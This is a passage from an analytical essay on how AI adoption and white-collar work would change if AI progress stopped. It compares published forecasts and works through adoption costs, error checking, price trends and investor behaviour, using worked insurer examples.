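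In January 2026, Amodei predicted AI as capable as all humans within two years, but Fortune (2026) reported that he thought slow diffusion would limit displacement to half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years. Bricken therefore expected at least as much from a stall as Amodei, the head of his company, expected from rapid progress. The two forecasts are compatible if Bricken meant that AI would be able to do the tasks, rather than that firms would have handed them over to AI.

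Patel answered Bricken in a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) website. He wrote that if progress stopped that day, less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would go away. He was judging Claude 4 Opus and its rivals, which he rated five out of ten at simple jobs such as picking clips from a transcript. He argued that collecting more data would change little as long as models couldn't learn on the job, so his forecast covers continued data collection as well as a complete stop.

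Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the essay that he was also sceptical of "massive white collar automation without further AI progress", but he thought Patel had picked the wrong examples. Some extra training would probably be enough for the podcast jobs, but nobody had yet turned that training into an easy-to-use feature. He expected models to fail at longer programming projects for a different reason, because they got confused or worked badly on their own. On this view, if progress stopped, existing models could still be trained to do Patel's podcast jobs but would not automate most office work.

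At the end of 2025, Ethan Mollick told Knowledge at Wharton (2025) that "we could stop with AI development today and have 10 years of disruption". In a March 2026 social media post, reproduced in gentic.news' *The AI Plateau* (2026), he predicted that existing models would transform "a substantial portion of white collar work, often unrecognizably", over five to ten years. He reasoned that people would work out how to use the models despite their limitations. This would not require any further AI progress.

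| Forecaster | Date | Models | Kind of stop | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken | May 2025 | Spring 2025 | Cap, loosely defined | AI automates white-collar tasks within five years |
| Patel | June 2025 | Claude 4 Opus and rivals | Freeze or cap | Less than 25% of white-collar employment goes |
| Greenblatt | June 2025 | Claude 4 Opus and rivals | Not specified | No mass automation of white-collar work |
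| Mollick | End of 2025 | Late 2025 | Freeze is enough | Ten years of disruption |
| Mollick | March 2026 | Early 2026 | Freeze is enough | A substantial part of white-collar work changes in five to ten years |

All five forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. If progress stopped at the end of 2026, people would still have much better models than the ones Patel judged. By February 2026 he had already raised his rating for choosing clips to seven out of ten.

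The forecasts also measure different things. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims staff. Ten years after a freeze, AI does half of their old tasks, 15 jobs have gone, and the other 85 people spend their days on disputes and fraud checks that used to go to specialists. Mollick's prediction is right for this office because the work is unrecognisable, and Patel's is right because fewer than a quarter of the jobs disappeared.

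### How large a change would count

Patel's 25 per cent is an upper limit, and a very high one for a sceptic. The United States has perhaps 80 million white-collar workers, depending on the definition, so a quarter of them is 20 million people, or about one in eight workers. If those jobs disappeared over ten years, the country would lose 2 million a year, compared with the 1.7 million or so people whom American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. If they disappeared within two years, the loss would be more than twice as large as in the recession of 2008–10, when the country lost nearly 9 million jobs.

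Earlier technologies suggest a standard for what counts as reshaping society. Farming's share of American workers fell from about a quarter in 1920 to under a tenth in 1960, and tractors were one of the causes. Families moved to towns and children stayed longer at school. Automatic telephone switching, by contrast, reshaped the work of telephone operators but little else, because young women found other jobs.

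A reasonable standard for a large change would be that, within about twenty years, either one in ten workers leaves their current kind of work or AI raises output per hour by 10 per cent. The American computer boom roughly met the second threshold. On Anthropic's more cautious estimates, the models of late 2025 would fall a little short of that threshold in ten years even if everyone used them, but those estimates leave out gains from reorganising work. Patel's forecast allows for outcomes well above the first threshold and far below it.

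### The causes of delay, one by one

A stop would affect each cause of slow adoption differently.

| Cause of delay | Freeze | Cap | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers wait for a better model | Disappears | Mostly disappears | Persists |
| AI is too expensive for heavy use | Shrinks slowly | Shrinks quickly | Shrinks if cheaper models still appear |
| Models lack an ability | Permanent, apart from workarounds | Shrinks for common tasks | Persists until progress resumes |
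| Records, software and procedures are unsuitable | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks a little |
| Staff have to check the results | Shrinks, but some checking is permanent | Shrinks further | Persists |
| Workers lose by adopting AI | Persists until managers change the incentives | Same | Same |
| Laws and liability stand in the way | Persists until lawmakers, courts and insurers act | Same | Mostly persists |

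Rosenberg argued that a firm has a reason to put off buying a machine if it expects a better one soon. With AI, this applies less to a $20 subscription than to the work of fitting a model to a particular business. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that firms invest years in training people, some of whom don't repay the cost for a long time. He thinks most firms are right not to invest as much in an AI system while models improve so quickly, but that it would start to be worth doing if progress stalled.

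Suppose an insurer can adapt a model to its claims for $300,000, saving $150,000 a year until a better general model makes the adaptation worthless.

| Time until a better model arrives | Savings | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $50,000 | −$250,000 |
| 1 year | $150,000 | −$150,000 |
| 2 years | $300,000 | $0 |
| 10 years | $1,500,000 | +$1,200,000 |

Anthropic released three models in the ten months that He and colleagues studied, so four months is not extreme. In practice, some of the work, such as a tidy set of past claims, would carry over to the next model and reduce the loss. Even so, a pause would encourage this kind of investment much less than a freeze would. An insurer that had to wait six months to start would lose money on the investment if the pause lasted two years.

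#### Checking the work of a model that doesn't change

A firm can check less of a model's work once it knows how often the model makes mistakes. As a statistical rule of thumb, if you check a number of cases and find no mistakes, you can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below three divided by that number. To show that a model makes mistakes in fewer than 1 per cent of claims, an insurer has to check 300 claims without finding a mistake, which takes three months at 100 claims a month. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, it has to check 3,000, which takes two and a half years.

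If a new model replaces the old one every four months, the insurer can meet the first standard each time but has only a month to benefit from it. It can never meet the second. In a freeze it could meet both, and an insurance company could price coverage for the remaining errors. A two-year pause would end six months too early for the insurer to meet the second, stricter standard.

The test may show that the model makes mistakes in 2 per cent of claims. In a freeze that rate would hardly fall, so someone would have to keep checking its work for as long as the firm used it. Under a cap, a developer could use the mistakes to train the model.

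#### What a model can't do

A freeze would make many of the models' weaknesses permanent. Patel complained that Claude Code often undid an improvement they had made together because its summary of their session left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz replied that people solve this by writing the reason into the code as a comment, which the model will read next time. That fix doesn't need a better model, and neither do fixes for many other small irritations. But Patel thinks written notes work much better in programming than elsewhere, and compares using them to teaching someone the saxophone by handing over instructions from the last student who failed.

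Training a model for a particular task, which a cap allows, would pay for itself on some tasks and not on others. Suppose it costs $2 million to collect examples of a task and train a model on them. If 50,000 people who earn $80,000 a year spend 5 per cent of their time on the task, their employers pay $200 million a year for that time, and the training is a bargain. If only 20 such people in one company do the task, their time on it costs $80,000 a year, and the training would take 25 years to pay for itself even if it saved all of that time. The biologist's slides in Patel's example are closer to the second case.

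If AI progress stopped, Bricken is probably right about common tasks such as processing invoices, and Patel is right about the many small tasks that differ between workplaces. Office jobs contain both, so AI could take over a large share of tasks while few whole jobs disappeared. Cheaper training would favour Bricken's view. If training cost $20,000, automating the small task would recover that cost in three months.

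#### Pay, habits and the law

In all three cases, old records and unwritten rules would gradually become less of an obstacle, because staff can digitise the records and write down the rules without a better model. A freeze would give them more time to do this and more certainty that the results would last.

A stop in AI progress would give office workers no new reason to help with tools that threaten their pay. Most firms in Sialkot left the new die unused because it threatened the cutters' pay, even though no better one was about to appear. A stop might make office workers less afraid, if they could see which parts of their jobs the models would never do.

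Lawmakers would find a fixed technology easier to regulate, but they would still have to act. Amodei argues that society needs more time for public debate about AI, which a slowdown would provide. But a year or two isn't long for legislation. Even the American law that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records took about six years to get most of them to do so. Most of the legal obstacles of late 2026 would still exist at the end of such a pause.

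### Would prices keep falling?

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of models from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated the cost of running each one on standard tests. For the best-value models, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Across all models it fell roughly half as fast. On a test of hard science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

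They attributed the fall in costs to more efficient methods, which cut costs by a factor of about three a year, and to cheaper hardware and stronger competition, which accounted for the rest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates yearly gains of about 1.3 times from hardware and 3.2 times from methods, but warns that estimates of the gains from methods differ tenfold.

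*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a slower fall in prices across the whole market from January 2025 to July 2026. Its index, which adjusts list prices for the quality of the models as statisticians do with computers, fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a wide margin of error. The prices of individual models fell by only about 7 per cent a year. Buyers got more for their money almost entirely because better new models arrived at similar prices. Half of the index's fall came in February and September 2025, two months with important releases. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

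This matters a great deal for a freeze, because no new models would arrive. The table shows what AI work that costs $100 today would cost after five years at each rate.

| What continues | Yearly change | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Price cuts on existing models (Zhu) | Falls 7% | $70 |
| Hardware improvements alone (Tadepalli) | Falls 1.3-fold | $27 |
| The whole market's quality-adjusted trend (Zhu) | Falls 40% | $8 |
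| The best-value models' trend, low end (Gundlach and colleagues) | Falls 5-fold | 3 cents |

The first two rows are a rough guide to a freeze and the last two to a cap. In a freeze the price would probably fall faster than the first row suggests. Companies now have little reason to cut the price of a model they will soon replace, but they would have to compete on price if they all sold the same models for years. Anyone can run open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model, so competition would push their price towards the cost of the hardware. Engineers could also write more efficient software for running the existing models.

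Hardware gains alone would still make more uses of AI worthwhile. A 1.3-fold annual improvement cuts costs by about 23 per cent a year. Svanberg and colleagues expected the share of computer-vision tasks worth automating to roughly double in ten years if costs fell at close to that rate.

Lower prices don't always make work cheaper, because newer models often produce much more text to finish a job. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, and Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen. Under a cap, nobody would build larger models to chase higher scores, so this source of rising costs would largely disappear.

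Low prices would also have a limited effect, because people would still have to do the work that AI can't. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, free and unlimited AI that could do a fifth of the tasks would raise research output by at most 77 per cent. If it could do half of them, output could rise nearly sixfold. So if AI progress stopped, falling prices would matter most in jobs where AI can already do a large share of the work.

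### If investors left

Investors have valued AI companies on the expectation of much better models, and many would sell if they believed progress had ended. Valuations could also fall first, if investors lost patience, and progress could slow as a result.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much AI progress depends on spending. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. In the paper's model, if the computing power that companies use for research and training grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028, AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. By the same logic, progress would gradually stop if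 computing power stopped growing.

But Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power, not the supply of researchers, limits progress, which rules out AI speeding up its own improvement. Tadepalli simulated that possibility with fixed computing power and staff numbers, and progress accelerated by itself in 49 per cent of the runs. So a loss of investment might stop progress or only slow it for a while.

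The companies that sell AI could survive a stop in progress even if their share prices fell sharply. Suppose a company earns $30 billion a year and spends $15 billion running its models and $25 billion on research and training, so it loses $10 billion a year. After a stop, it would no longer need the research and training, so it could make a profit of $15 billion a year, or halve its prices and break even on the same sales volume. Investors who had paid for growth would still lose most of their money.

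The effect on customers is less certain. An AI company in financial trouble might raise prices or end the free service that most users rely on. Firms might hesitate to rebuild their work around a supplier that could go bankrupt. Open-weight models would partly protect these firms, because another company could run the models if the supplier failed.

For years after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, other firms had cheap use of the fibre-optic cables laid by failed companies. AI chips don't last as long as cables. If nobody replaced the chips, computing capacity would start to shrink within several years, just as firms were learning to use it. Adoption could therefore suffer more if AI progress stopped because investment collapsed than if it stopped while companies kept investing in data centres.

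### Changes that people make on their own

Most obstacles to adopting AI affect organisations rather than individuals. A student who wants a chatbot to write an essay needs no budget, contract or legal approval. When Mollick talked about ten years of disruption, he pointed out that people already used AI for companionship and for help with school, and said that this change was "baked in". A halt in AI progress would hardly slow it, because the models can already do these things well enough for many users and the tools are free or cheap.

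Criminals can use AI without reorganising a large company. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after a video call in which everyone else, including a senior manager, was a computer-generated fake. The models that made this possible were far weaker than those of late 2026.

Institutions respond to such changes at their usual speed, and in the meantime habits form without anyone having decided on them. Much of the harm or benefit would never appear in the output figures, which don't count the effects on a lonely person who talks to a chatbot for two hours an evening, or on a pupil who learns less, or more, by using one. These changes could reshape society by any reasonable test while the economy grew at its normal rate.

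A freeze would help the people who have to respond to AI. A bank that recognises customers by their voices has to assume that criminals can now copy those voices, and any replacement may fail against the next model. If the models stopped improving, a check that worked against today's fakes would keep working for longer, though criminals would still find new ways to use the same tools. Schools have a harder problem. A teacher can make sure pupils write their own essays by having them write in class, but then she has to give up the longer work they used to do at home.
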